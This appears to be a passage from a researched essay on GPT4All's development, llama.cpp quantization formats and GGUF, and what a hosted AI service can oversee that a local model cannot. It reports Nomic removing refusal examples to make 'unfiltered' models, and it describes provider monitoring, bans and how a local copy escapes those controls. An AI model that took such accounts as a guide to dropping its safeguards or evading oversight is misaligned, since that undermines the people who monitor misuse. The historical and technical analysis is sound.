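These figures probably overstate both effects. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The reference answer to "name of the bird in the lion king" is "Zazu", so a friendly sentence containing the name would be marked wrong. A student trained on conversations could therefore lose points for chatty answers, and one trained on answers of a few words could gain points just by being brief. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational data clashed with the format of their tests. But this mismatch does not explain why their students also failed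 to improve at programming or general knowledge.

Their explanation is similar to OpenAI's for InstructGPT, that tuning mainly brings out what a model already has. The original training uses roughly a thousand times as much text as the imitation data. They add that imitating a better-informed teacher may do harm, because a student that learns to give confident answers to questions whose answers it doesn't know is learning to guess.

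GPT4All's reasoning scores fit this account, although the tests were different and Nomic's data had more programming questions. Later distillation went better than the paper's title suggests. In 2025, for example, small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became much better at mathematics. But those models started from stronger base models than LLaMA and learned from long worked solutions rather than ordinary chat. Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to work well between models of similar underlying ability, and had left open whether better ways of collecting examples would help.

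### Removing refusals from the data

The Berkeley student models also learned ChatGPT's refusals, so they produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of its conversations. Gudibande and colleagues saw this as an advantage of imitation, since a developer could copy the results of OpenAI's safety training at almost no cost.

Nomic AI took refusals out instead, in several rounds. The March report mentions only prompts to which GPT-3.5-Turbo "failed to respond", but in their later history Anand and colleagues wrote that they had removed data in which it "refused to respond". They evidently missed some. Soon after the release, Nomic AI's *Update README.md* added a link to a second, "unfiltered" 4-bit model, which the team had trained with all refusals removed. There would have been no reason to make it if the first round had caught them all. (The name is confusing, because the unfiltered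 model came from the more heavily filtered data.)

The next rounds of filtering were for GPT4All-J, the successor from April. According to Nomic AI's *Training GPT4All-J*, the team made version 1.1 by removing every example that contained the phrase "AI language model", and version 1.2 by also removing replies like "I'm sorry, I can't answer".

One aim was better data. A refusal does not show a student model how to do the task, and GPT-3.5-Turbo also apologized in response to harmless requests. Nomic's third trial model did the same. When the team asked it for a Python script to request data from a web address, it replied that it was sorry, could not give a specific answer and needed more details. A broader objection to refusals was also a motive. Anand and colleagues began their history of the project by complaining that GPT-4 refused "a wide variety of queries", and gave this as one of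 the reasons developers wanted open alternatives.

Whatever the motive, removing refusals from the training data takes away examples that could have taught the model to withhold what it already knows, which leaves its behavior closer to the base model's. It doesn't add dangerous knowledge. Untuned LLaMA, which had no such training, wrote the scam message for the two senators without objecting.

Filtering by phrase is also imprecise. It would remove a harmless answer from version 1.1 if GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that "as an AI language model" it had no favourite colour but that many people liked blue, and it would keep a refusal that didn't use a filtered phrase.

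It is hard to tell how much all this changed, because neither the March report nor the two later papers give a refusal rate for any version or any test with harmful requests. Most of the original prompts were ordinary questions about programming and everyday matters, so even the complete data may have contained few examples of GPT-3.5-Turbo refusing dangerous requests. In that case, the standard model would not have learned much caution either. Anand and colleagues counted GPT4All among "unfiltered language models" that malicious users could exploit, though they thought the benefits of wide access outweighed that risk. Any differences in data quality between versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 had little visible effect on the reasoning tests, where their averages were within a point of one another.

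### The licence problem and GPT4All-J

Meta and OpenAI had both placed conditions on what went into GPT4All. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let researchers copy LLaMA and build on it only for "non-commercial research purposes". The 14 March 2023 version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* barred customers from using OpenAI's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Customers who kept to the terms received whatever rights OpenAI had in the output and could sell or publish it.

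Anand and colleagues acknowledged both restrictions and released the model for research only. They described OpenAI's rule as a ban on models that compete "commercially", a word that OpenAI had not used. It is debatable whether a free offline assistant competes with ChatGPT. OpenAI could suspend the account of a customer who broke its terms, but it could do little about the answers themselves, because Nomic had already published the data for anyone to download, including people who had never agreed to those terms. OpenAI kept the rule in its *Business Terms* (2023) that August, but expressly allowed customers to train models that mainly classify or organize data.

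Nomic labelled the first model's files "GPL-3.0", an open source licence that permits commercial use, although its own report prohibited commercial use. In the GPT4All-J report, the team wrote of LLaMA's "non-commercial GPL license", which is contradictory because the GPL allows commercial use. They had probably confused Meta's licence for the LLaMA code, which was the GPL, with its licence for the weights.

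Nomic also stated that it was not distributing LLaMA 7B. But its 4-bit file ran without any other model file, so it must have contained LLaMA's weights, rounded and slightly altered.

Many people wanted a version they could use in a business, so the team repeated the training on GPT-J, an older model with about 6 billion weights, released under the permissive Apache 2 licence. They published the result, GPT4All-J, under the same licence. This solved the problem with Meta but not the one with OpenAI, since the training data still came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, as Anand and colleagues pointed out in the report. GPT-J was also a weaker model to start from, and GPT4All-J averaged about two points lower than the LLaMA version on the reasoning tests.

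The new training set had about 800,000 examples. Many of the additions were poems, songs and stories, because earlier versions tended to discuss how they would write a creative piece when asked for one. The team generated prompts by filling in a template with a type of text, a subject and an author to imitate. GPU time for all the experiments cost about $5,000, which a sponsor paid, and the final run cost about $200.

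### From a model to an application

GPT4All gained more than 20,000 stars on GitHub in its first week, and several hundred people came to an event in New York three days after the release. The first model came with a program that users started by typing a command. With GPT4All-J, Nomic offered installers for Windows, macOS and Ubuntu that set up a chat window with the model included, so users no longer had to find a model file or know what one was.

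Snoozy followed later in the spring. The team went back to LLaMA, this time the 13B version, so the model again could not be used commercially. Nomic AI's *Model Card for GPT4All-13b-snoozy* again gives the licence as the GPL. The team trained Snoozy on 739,259 pairs, which now included the training data for Dolly, a Databricks model. When it came out, Snoozy had the highest average on the seven tests of any model GPT4All supported.

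It was also more or less the end of Nomic's attempt to build the best model itself. Organizations with far more money had begun to release their own models, and users mostly wanted versions of those that would run on their computers. Nomic decided to focus on compressing other groups' models and making them easy to use. By August the program supported more than 35 models, including two "uncensored" versions of a model called Wizard. These were advertised as having no refusals, and users could choose them from the same list as the others.

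Nomic AI's release notes show the program gradually becoming a general chat application. It could run a small server on the user's computer that other programs could send requests to as if it were ChatGPT's. A feature called LocalDocs let a model draw on the user's documents. From version 2.4.2, users with an OpenAI account could also talk to ChatGPT in the same window, though those conversations were sent to OpenAI.

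Conversations with a local model stayed on the user's computer by default, as Nomic AI promised on its website. Users could choose to contribute to the "Datalake", a collection of chats for training future models. At first they did this by rating the model's replies and suggesting better ones. On 3 May, *Changes the datalake feature so all conversations are captured when opted-in* (Treat, 2023) extended the collection to whole conversations. The notice in the program read: "You should have no expectation of chat privacy when this feature is enabled." Anyone would be able to download the chats, although Nomic AI's *gpt4all-datalake* allowed people to submit them anonymously.

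Nomic could therefore read some of what people did with its models, but only if they chose to share it. This was useful for training but almost no help in noticing misuse, since someone with harmful plans could leave the option off.

The user numbers have the same limitation. Anand and colleagues reported more than 50,000 monthly users of the desktop program at the beginning of August, over a quarter of whom used it every day of the week. They counted only people who had agreed to share usage data, so the true number was higher, perhaps much higher. The share of daily users may be too high, because enthusiasts are probably more willing to share their data. The count also left out people who ran the models only from their own Python programs or directly with llama.cpp.

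On 19 October Nomic released version 2.5.0, which could read only GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp had adopted in August. It added support for newer models such as Mistral 7B, in files of 3 to 8 GB. In the README, Anand and colleagues warned that files from earlier versions, including the GPT4All models of the spring, would no longer work. The desktop program updated itself, so Nomic could in effect withdraw a model from its own application. Users still had their copies of the old models, though, and the team offered a way to keep using them by running old versions of the program offline.

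## How the llama.cpp quantization formats work, from Q4_0 to GGUF

A "4-bit" model file stores a small integer for each weight and, for each group of weights, a scale that converts the integers back into approximate weights. In 2023, the llama.cpp developers repeatedly changed how they chose and packed these numbers. The changes produced more accurate models at the same file size, but some of them meant that new versions of the program could not read users' existing files.

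### One scale for 32 weights

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. In Q4_0, llama.cpp's original 4-bit format, these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The program goes through each weight matrix in blocks of 32 neighbouring weights, picks a scale s for the block and converts each weight w to an integer q:

q = w ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number from −8 to 7

To run the model, llama.cpp restores each weight as s × q, where s is the scale and q is the stored integer. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.33 is divided by 0.1 to give 3.3, which is rounded to 3 and restored as 0.30. The restored values are 0.1 apart, so rounding usually changes a weight by no more than 0.05.

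The scale is the weight with the largest absolute value in the block, sign included, divided by −8. If that weight is −0.8, the scale is 0.1 and the weight comes back unchanged. If it is +0.8, the scale is −0.1 and 0.33 is stored as −3, which still comes back as 0.30. The error can exceed half a step only for a large weight whose sign is opposite to that of the weight that sets the scale. In the block with −0.8, a weight of 0.79 would round to 8, but the integers stop at 7, so it comes back as 0.70.

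Most weights in a matrix are small and a few are much larger. If all 16.8 million weights of a LLaMA attention matrix shared one scale, the largest would set the step size, and most of the others would round to zero or close to it. When each block of 32 weights has its own scale, an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 31 others in its block.

The scales also take up space. Q4_0 originally stored each one as a 32-bit number, so a block of 32 weights needed 128 bits for the integers and 32 for the scale, or 5.0 bits per weight. The size of the unfiltered GPT4All model from spring 2023 matches this figure. A copy uploaded to Hugging Face by the user faisalhr1997 is 4,212,860,154 bytes (33.70 billion bits), and LLaMA 7B has 6.738 billion weights, which gives 5.00 bits per weight. The file is just over a megabyte larger than it would be at five bits per weight because it also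 contains the vocabulary and some short lists of numbers that llama.cpp does not round.

On 19 May 2023, llama.cpp's *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0* cut the scale from 32 bits to 16. This reduced each block to 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, and shrank the file by a tenth. The 7B model's perplexity stayed at 6.1565, so the scales had evidently been more precise than necessary.

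The table shows the formats available after that change, with the perplexity of LLaMA 7B in each. Q5_0 and Q8_0 work like Q4_0 but with 5-bit and 8-bit integers. Q4_1 and Q5_1 also store a minimum for each block.

| Format | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Increase over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16.0 | 5.9066 | |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 5.9070 | 0.0004 |
| Q5_1 | 6.0 | 5.9481 | 0.0415 |
| Q5_0 | 5.5 | 5.9862 | 0.0796 |
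| Q4_1 | 5.0 | 6.0912 | 0.1846 |
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 6.1565 | 0.2499 |

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, uses a standard approximation for these formats, in which the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero. The average squared error is then the step size squared, divided by 12. One more bit doubles the number of integers and roughly halves the step, so the average squared error falls to about a quarter. The increase in perplexity from quantization shrinks by a similar factor, 3.1 from Q4_0 to Q5_0 and 4.4 from Q4_1 to Q5_1.

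### What a stored minimum adds

Q4_0 always places its 16 integers around zero, so some go unused when a block's weights are not balanced around zero. If the weights run from −0.2 to 0.7, the step must be 0.7 ÷ 8 = 0.0875 to reach the largest weight, and the block uses only 11 of the integers. The other five represent weights below −0.2, which the block does not contain.

Q4_1 stores the block's smallest weight, m, as well as a scale, s. It represents each weight as a whole number of steps up from m, q, which runs from 0 to 15, and restores the weight as m + s × q. The step size is s, the difference between the largest and smallest weights divided by 15. In the example this is 0.9 ÷ 15 = 0.06, so the largest rounding error falls from about 0.044 to 0.03. A block balanced around zero gains little. If the weights ran from −0.7 to 0.7, Q4_1's step would be 0.093, slightly coarser than Q4_0's,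 though Q4_1 would reach both ends of the range.

On LLaMA 7B, the minimum in Q4_1 removed about a quarter of the perplexity increase and added half a bit per weight. Until 19 May it had added a full bit, because the scale and the minimum each took 32 bits. Q4_1 then took 6.0 bits per weight. It was larger and less accurate than Q5_0, which already had 16-bit scales, so there was little reason to use it except speed.

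### The k-quants of June 2023

Iwan Kawrakow, a contributor to llama.cpp, had noticed that blocks of 16 weights gave lower perplexity than blocks of 32. In late April he considered blocks of 8 in *QX_4 quantization* (ikawrakow, 2023), but the scales were again the problem. A 16-bit scale for 8 weights adds 2 bits per weight, so a 4-bit format would need 6 bits per weight, as many as the best 5-bit format.

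He solved this by quantizing the scales too. He grouped 16 blocks of 8 weights into a "super-block", stored each block's scale as an 8-bit integer, and added one 16-bit number to convert those integers into real scales. This reduced storage from 6 to 5.125 bits per weight. Perplexity was practically the same with super-blocks of 64, 128 or 256 weights, and the largest needed the least extra space.

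The new format lowered LLaMA 7B's perplexity only slightly at 4 bits, from 6.16 in Q4_0 to 6.14. At 2 bits, perplexity fell from 10.63 with ordinary blocks of 16 to 8.36. Fine-grained scales matter more at 2 bits because each weight is stored as one of only four integers.

The formats that llama.cpp adopted in June, known as k-quants, keep the super-block but use 256 weights and mostly larger blocks than Kawrakow first proposed. The 4-bit version, Q4_K, has eight blocks of 32 weights, each with its own scale and minimum. This is its layout in llama.cpp's code:

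| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 2 | a 16-bit number d, the unit for the eight scales |
| 2 | a 16-bit number d_min, the unit for the eight minimums |
| 12 | eight scales and eight minimums, 6 bits each |
| 128 | 256 integers from 0 to 15, 4 bits each |

Q4_K stores 256 weights in 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. Eight Q4_0 blocks hold the same number of weights in the same space, but Q4_K also stores a minimum for every block, as Q4_1 does.

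To restore a weight, the program first works out the scale and minimum of its block:

weight = (d × block scale) × q − (d_min × block minimum)

For example, suppose d is 0.002 and the block's 6-bit scale is 50, so the step is 0.1. Suppose also that d_min is 0.02 and the block's 6-bit minimum is 40, so the lowest value is −0.8. A weight of 0.33 is 11.3 steps above that. It rounds to 11, which decodes to 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.30, the same result as in Q4_0. The drawback is that the scale and minimum are also approximate, since each has only 64 possible values.

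The other k-quants vary the same plan:

| Format | Blocks in a super-block | Minimum? | Bytes for 256 weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 16 of 16 weights | yes | 84 | 2.625 |
| Q3_K | 16 of 16 weights | no | 110 | 3.4375 |
| Q4_K | 8 of 32 weights | yes | 144 | 4.5 |
| Q5_K | 8 of 32 weights | yes | 176 | 5.5 |
| Q6_K | 16 of 16 weights | no | 210 | 6.5625 |

(A comment in the code and *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*, a widely copied summary, both give 2.5625 for Q2_K. That counts only one of its two 16-bit numbers.)

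At 5 bits, the new design roughly halved the increase in perplexity caused by quantization. According to llama.cpp's list of formats, LLaMA 7B's perplexity rises by 0.0400 in Q5_K_S, which is almost entirely Q5_K, and by 0.0796 in a Q5_0 file of about the same size.

In llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, Kawrakow reported that Q4_K was at least as fast as Q4_0 on a CPU, despite its more complicated layout. Q5_K was about 20% slower than Q4_K with a file about 22% larger, and Q6_K was about 40% slower with a file about 44% larger, as expected when memory speed is the limit. On Apple's chips, however, Q3_K was 22% slower than Q4_K although its files are smaller, presumably because unpacking 3-bit integers takes more work.

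The same notes include a warning about judging a quantized model by its answers. Kawrakow's first GPU code for Q2_K had a multiplication bug, but the 7B model's replies to a few prompts "looked perfectly reasonable". He noticed the bug only when larger models produced nonsense.

Quantization also changes which model is best for a given amount of memory. LLaMA 13B in Q4_0 takes about 7.3 GB and has a perplexity of 5.39. LLaMA 7B at 16 bits takes 13.5 GB and has a perplexity of 5.91, so the larger model is better even though its file is little more than half the size. (The two models split text into the same tokens, so their perplexities are comparable.) The larger model loses this advantage at very low precision. In Kawrakow's experimental 2-bit format, the 13B model took 5.3 GB and had a perplexity of 6.74, while the 7B model in Q5_1 took 5.1 GB and had a perplexity of 5.95.

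### S, M and L

Rounding does more damage in some parts of a model than in others, so a k-quant file mixes formats. The last letter of its name indicates the relative size of the mix. Q4_K_S ("small") uses Q4_K nearly everywhere, while Q4_K_M ("medium") gives more of the sensitive matrices extra bits. The 3-bit family also has a "large" version, Q3_K_L.

Developers found the sensitive matrices by experiment. In llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* (August 2023), Kawrakow used 6 bits instead of 4 for two matrices in each of the first two layers of Llama 2 7B. One computes the values that the attention mechanism passes between tokens, and the other is the last matrix in the layer's feed-forward part. This enlarged the Q4_K_S file by less than 1% and lowered perplexity from 6.00 to 5.91.

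The average number of bits in a file is therefore higher than its main format suggests. For Llama 2 7B, llama.cpp's documentation gives 4.58 bits per weight for Q4_K_S and 4.84 for Q4_K_M, although Q4_K itself takes 4.5. The usual Q4_K_M recipe stores the output matrix and half of the two sensitive kinds of matrix in Q6_K. Those contain about 1.12 billion of the model's 6.74 billion weights, or one sixth:

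(5/6 × 4.5) + (1/6 × 6.5625) ≈ 4.84

The bit count in a format's name is most misleading at the low end. A Q2_K file of Llama 2 7B averages 3.35 bits per weight, because after Kawrakow's August changes most of it was in Q3_K. Only the token embedding table and two attention matrices stayed at 2 bits. The new file was slightly smaller than the old Q2_K file and had much lower perplexity, 6.38 instead of 6.82.

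### Rounding with the help of sample text

A format determines how a program decodes the integers but not how the quantizer chooses them, and the nearest integer is not always the best choice. Later in the August work, Kawrakow lowered the perplexity of Q4_K_S from 5.91 to 5.88 at the same file size, just by picking better scales and minimums. Any copy of llama.cpp that could read the old file could read the improved one.

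Sample text makes a better choice possible. Each row of a weight matrix multiplies a list of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by its weights and adds up the results. If rounding changes each weight wᵢ by an error eᵢ, the sum is off by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …. When the inputs vary independently around zero, the average square of that error is

e₁² × (average of x₁²) + e₂² × (average of x₂²) + …

If one weight's input is typically ten times as large as another's, an error in that weight therefore counts a hundred times as much. In January 2024, llama.cpp added support for an "importance matrix", a record of these average squares. A user collects them by running the original model on some text, and the quantizer then picks scales and integers that keep the weighted sum small. The finished model doesn't need the matrix to run. The developers also added checks in llama.cpp's *2-bit quantizations* to stop people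 from making some of the lowest-bit files without an importance matrix.

At such low precision, llama.cpp's later formats also stop rounding each weight separately. The 1.5-bit format restricts each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale (with a small shift) and encodes eight weights together. llama.cpp's *Better 1.5 bit quantization* allows only 2,048 of the 6,561 possible combinations, so 11 bits can identify each one, which is less than 1.4 bits per weight before the scales. Other formats replace the evenly spaced integers with a list of values that are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Kawrakow (2024) used one of these formats in his own version of llama.cpp. It increased perplexity on Llama 3.1 8B by 1.77%, compared with 2.9% for Q4_K_S, though it uses the same 4.5 bits per weight as Q4_K.

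GPTQ, a 2022 method popular for models run on GPUs, uses sample text more thoroughly than an importance matrix does. The matrix records how large each input is, but GPTQ also accounts for which inputs rise and fall together. It rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far.

Suppose two inputs are always equal, their weights are 0.33 and 0.24, and the rounding step is 0.1. Ordinary rounding gives 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5 instead of 0.57. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.3, add the missing 0.03 to the second, and round the resulting 0.27 to 0.3. The second weight is now further from its original value, but the sum is 0.6, which is closer to 0.57. AWQ, another common method, measures the inputs to find a small set of important weights and enlarges them before rounding, so that they lose less precision.

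All these methods depend on the sample. A sample containing only English prose provides no information about the inputs that matter for Korean or computer code. Q4_0 and the original k-quants avoid this problem because they need only the weights.

*GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an "error wall" at around 3 to 4 bits per weight, below which methods that round weights one at a time lose a lot of quality. The paper's method starts from an existing file and uses gradient descent, the procedure used in training, to search for better integers, so that each part of the model gives nearly the same output on sample text as it did before quantization. Applied to a published Q2_K file of Qwen3-8B, the method raised the model's average on three difficult tests from 50.03 to 56.28. The result was still a Q2_K file, so much of the quality lost at 2 bits was due to the choice of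 integers rather than the format.

Developers can also avoid most of the loss by training a model to account for rounding. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 with most weights already at 4 bits. The 584 GB file in *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, from 2026, stores those weights in a slightly modified version of Q4_0, which dates from 2023. The format suits them because they already take only 16 values per group.

### Why files stopped working in May 2023

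Because llama.cpp maps model files straight into memory, a file must have exactly the layout that the program expects.

The developers changed that layout twice in eight days. In Q4_0, each byte holds two 4-bit integers. Before 12 May, these belonged to neighbouring weights, such as the first and second. In llama.cpp's *ggml : remove bit shuffling*, the developers paired the first weight of a block with the seventeenth, the second with the eighteenth, and so on. Processors handle many numbers at once, and with the new order they no longer had to rearrange the integers before multiplying. For the 7B model on four threads, the time per token fell from 56 to 50 milliseconds in Q4_0 and from 91 to 75 in Q5_0.

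A new program reading an old file would have put most of the weights in the wrong places. Any sequence of 4-bit integers is valid, so the program would have produced gibberish instead of an error message. The developers therefore raised the file's version number and made the program reject older files. They also dropped Q4_2, a format with blocks of 16 weights.

On 19 May, llama.cpp switched to 16-bit scales, which shortened every Q4_0 block from 20 bytes to 18. Users who had kept the 16-bit model files could quantize them again in minutes, but everyone else had to download a new version. Volunteers such as TheBloke (2023), who recorded the change in *New GGMLv3 format for breaking llama.cpp change May 19th commit 2d5db48* and uploaded replacement files the next day, did much of the work. Users could also keep the old version of the program, which still read the old files.

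llama.cpp went through five file layouts in ten weeks. The original GGML files had no version number. GGMF added one, along with scores for the tokenizer. GGJT added the padding that memory mapping needs, then went through two more versions in May.

Another weakness was that the files described the model with a short list of unlabeled numbers in a fixed order, such as the size of the vocabulary, the width of the model and the number of layers. A developer who needed one more number for a new kind of model could not add it without causing every existing program to misread the file. The files also didn't name the type of model, so a program had to be told in advance whether it was loading LLaMA or GPT-J.

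GGUF replaced these formats in August 2023. A GGUF file has four parts:

1. A header of 24 bytes with the letters "GGUF", the version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata, in which every entry has a name, a type and a value. The entry "general.architecture", for example, might have the value "llama", and "llama.context_length" the value 4096. The complete vocabulary is here too.
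3. A list of the tensors, with the name, dimensions, format and position of each.
4. The weights themselves.

Because GGUF's metadata entries have names, a program can look up the ones it needs and ignore the rest. Developers can therefore add information "without breaking compatibility", in the words of GGML's *GGUF* specification. One entry gives the version of the quantization layout, so a program can recognize weights packed in an older version. Each tensor also has its own format label, so a program can load a mixture like Q4_K_M without special handling.

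Even with GGUF, a program needs new code to support each new quantization format. The switch to GGUF also meant that users had to convert or replace their files again. But the quantization formats from before August 2023 carried over, and Q4_0 and the k-quants still work in current versions. GGUF is now settled enough for archivists to document. *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats, describes it for people who may have to open such files decades from now.

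### Thirteen formats on one model

For years, people chose between these formats mostly by perplexity and by advice on forums. In January 2026 Kurt published a comparison of 13 of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had released in 2024. Each version took five tests:

- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems that take several steps
- HellaSwag, the multiple-choice test of common sense that Nomic AI also used for GPT4All
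- IFEval, instructions that software can check, such as a word limit
- MMLU, exam questions from many subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions

The table gives the average score on all five, the GSM8K score, the perplexity on Wikitext-2 and the speed when generating text. The bits per weight follow from the file sizes. (They are higher than some of the estimates in Kurt's text, which puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5.)

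| Format | File size | Bits per weight | Average score | GSM8K | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16.1 GB | 16.0 | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 | 2.8 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 8.5 | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 | 5.0 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 GB | 6.6 | 69.23 | 78.17 | 7.35 | 6.3 |
| Q5_1 | 6.1 GB | 6.0 | 69.73 | 78.47 | 7.43 | 6.3 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 GB | 5.7 | 69.36 | 78.54 | 7.40 | 6.9 |
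| Q5_K_S | 5.6 GB | 5.6 | 69.02 | 75.66 | 7.43 | 6.0 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 5.6 | 69.92 | 79.08 | 7.43 | 6.7 |
| Q4_1 | 5.1 GB | 5.1 | 68.79 | 76.04 | 7.72 | 6.8 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 4.9 | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 | 5.1 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 GB | 4.7 | 69.17 | 77.33 | 7.62 | 4.7 |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 GB | 4.6 | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 | 4.4 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 4.3 | 68.78 | 74.07 | 7.81 | 7.9 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 4.0 | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 | 6.5 |
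| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 3.6 | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 | 9.9 |

Q4_K_M shrinks the file by 69% and lowers the average score by a third of a point. Q3_K_S saves another 1.3 GB but lowers the average by four points. Its largest drop is on GSM8K, from 77.63 to 68.31, while on HellaSwag it loses less than one point.

This difference between the tests makes sense. In HellaSwag, the software compares the probabilities of a few given answers, and a small error rarely changes which is highest. In GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. If every problem took four steps, a fall from 94% to 91% in the chance of getting each step right would explain the whole drop.

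Many of the smaller differences in the table are probably noise. Kurt gives a standard error of about 1.15 points for most GSM8K scores, so the difference between two versions has a standard error of roughly 1.6. The nine-point drop for Q3_K_S is far outside that range, but the 1.5 points by which Q5_0 beats the original model are not. Treating the five tests as independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8. On that basis, nothing from Q4_K_S upward in bits can be told apart from the 16-bit model, and Q4_0 is a borderline case. (All versions answered the same questions, so a comparison question by question would be more precise, but Kurt reports only totals.)

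Kurt warns that the scores above the original's may be due to chance. He nevertheless ranks Q5_0 ahead of Q6_K and Q8_0 on the balance of file size and average score, because it is smaller and scored at most 0.7 points higher. The three rank the other way round on perplexity, which is better at detecting small differences because every version predicts the same few hundred thousand tokens. Kurt recommends Q6_K or Q8_0 for people who have memory to spare and want a model that behaves as much like the original as possible.

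The speeds are harder to interpret, and they are a poor guide to the speed of a personal computer. If memory were the only limit, as it nearly is on a laptop, the smallest files would be the fastest. Q3_K_S is the fastest, but Q4_0 is slower than Q8_0, whose file is almost twice as large. Kurt used a server with two processors and 96 cores, and even the 16-bit model ran at only 2.8 tokens per second, which means reading about 45 GB per second. A MacBook's M2 chip can read more than twice that. Something other than memory must have slowed the server, possibly the coordination of so many cores. Q4_0, Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M were among the four slowest quantized formats at generating text but were the three fastest at processing a prompt, so llama.cpp may arrange their weights in a way that favours prompt processing.

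The quality scores come from a single model with 8 billion weights, and the effect of quantization varies between models. Q4_0 increased the perplexity of the first LLaMA 7B by 0.25 and of LLaMA 13B by only 0.13. For the newer Llama 3 8B, llama.cpp's list gives an increase of 0.47. Larger models seem to lose less quality from rounding. Llama 3 may lose more because Meta trained it on far more text, so more of what it learned depends on the exact values of its weights. Kurt also made all the files without an importance matrix, while many of the files people download were made with one. An importance matrix would probably have improved the scores of the 3-bit versions.

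Figures in Kurt's appendix suggest that average scores can hide changes in behaviour. The GSM8K scores above give credit for the right number wherever it appears in the answer. Under a stricter rule that also requires the final answer in a set wording, the 16-bit model scored 24.64, Q4_K_M 14.48 and Q5_0 37.68. These gaps are at least six times their standard error. The three versions solved nearly the same share of the problems, so rounding had changed how the model phrased its answers without reducing its ability to solve the problems. None of the five tests measured whether rounding had also changed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

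## What a hosted service could oversee and a local copy could not, 2023 and 2024

A request typed into ChatGPT in 2023 went to OpenAI's computers, where the company could screen it, record it or close the account it came from. GPT4All kept requests on the user's laptop. OpenAI considered its oversight an advantage of hosting, and wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that offering its most capable models through its own services and API "allows us to monitor for and take action on misuse". But many people chose local models because nobody else could read what they typed.

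### Controls that end with the download

OpenAI stated in August 2023 that anyone who signed up for the API agreed to terms that included its usage policies. The account linked requests to a customer, whom the company could contact or stop serving. OpenAI had also required developers to register their applications, but it replaced that rule with monitoring in November 2022, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2023). Users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, although in April 2023 the company was still looking into ways to verify this.

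GPT4All users needed no account. Meta's research licence applied to the LLaMA weights in the first version, but Meta could not tell who was using them, and the licence was unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report from March 2023, the company monitored use of its models by screening text with fixed rules and with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a passage breaks a policy. It also offered some of its classifiers to developers for use in their own products. A local program can run a classifier too, but the user can turn it off.

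Screening for misuse is imprecise even on a provider's own computers. A request to find security flaws in code may come from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix them, which makes such misuse hard to recognize, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

Logs help a hosted service detect abuse because requests that look harmless individually can look suspicious together, such as ten thousand slightly different letters to pensioners. From March 2023, OpenAI kept API data for up to 30 days to check for abuse and then deleted it unless the law required otherwise. (The policy's English text appears in *OpenAI APIデータ利用ポリシー 日本語訳*, a Japanese translation.) Its staff investigated unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. With a local model, any record is on the user's own disk, and the user can delete it.

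A provider can also limit how many requests each customer sends. Anand and colleagues complained that access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's website was "severely rate limited". A local model is limited only by its speed. At 20 tokens per second, a laptop running day and night would write about 40,000 replies of 300 tokens in a week. Nomic AI had collected about a million answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo in a week, for $500. A paying API customer could therefore produce far more text than a laptop owner, whose advantage was that nobody else saw the traffic.

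OpenAI could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly sent forbidden requests, but nobody could ban a user from running a model already saved on their own disk. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) reports that new terms in November 2023 prohibited users from getting around the company's security measures and let them appeal a suspension.

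It is hard to say how well the bans worked. OpenAI did not say how many users it had warned or banned when it described its monitoring in the system card, and a banned user could presumably try to open another account. In *Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy, but it still believed that it had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach".

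The last of these controls was the power to change or withdraw a model. OpenAI looked for new ways people got past GPT-4's refusals and planned to use what it learned in later versions. The developer of a local model seldom sees such attempts and can't make anyone install a correction. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old file.

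Stanford's Alpaca shows how little a withdrawal could achieve. The university took the chatbot offline shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers, according to two senators' letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023). But the LLaMA weights it was built on were still circulating, and Nomic released its own version of the Alpaca recipe that same month.

### Safeguards that survive in part

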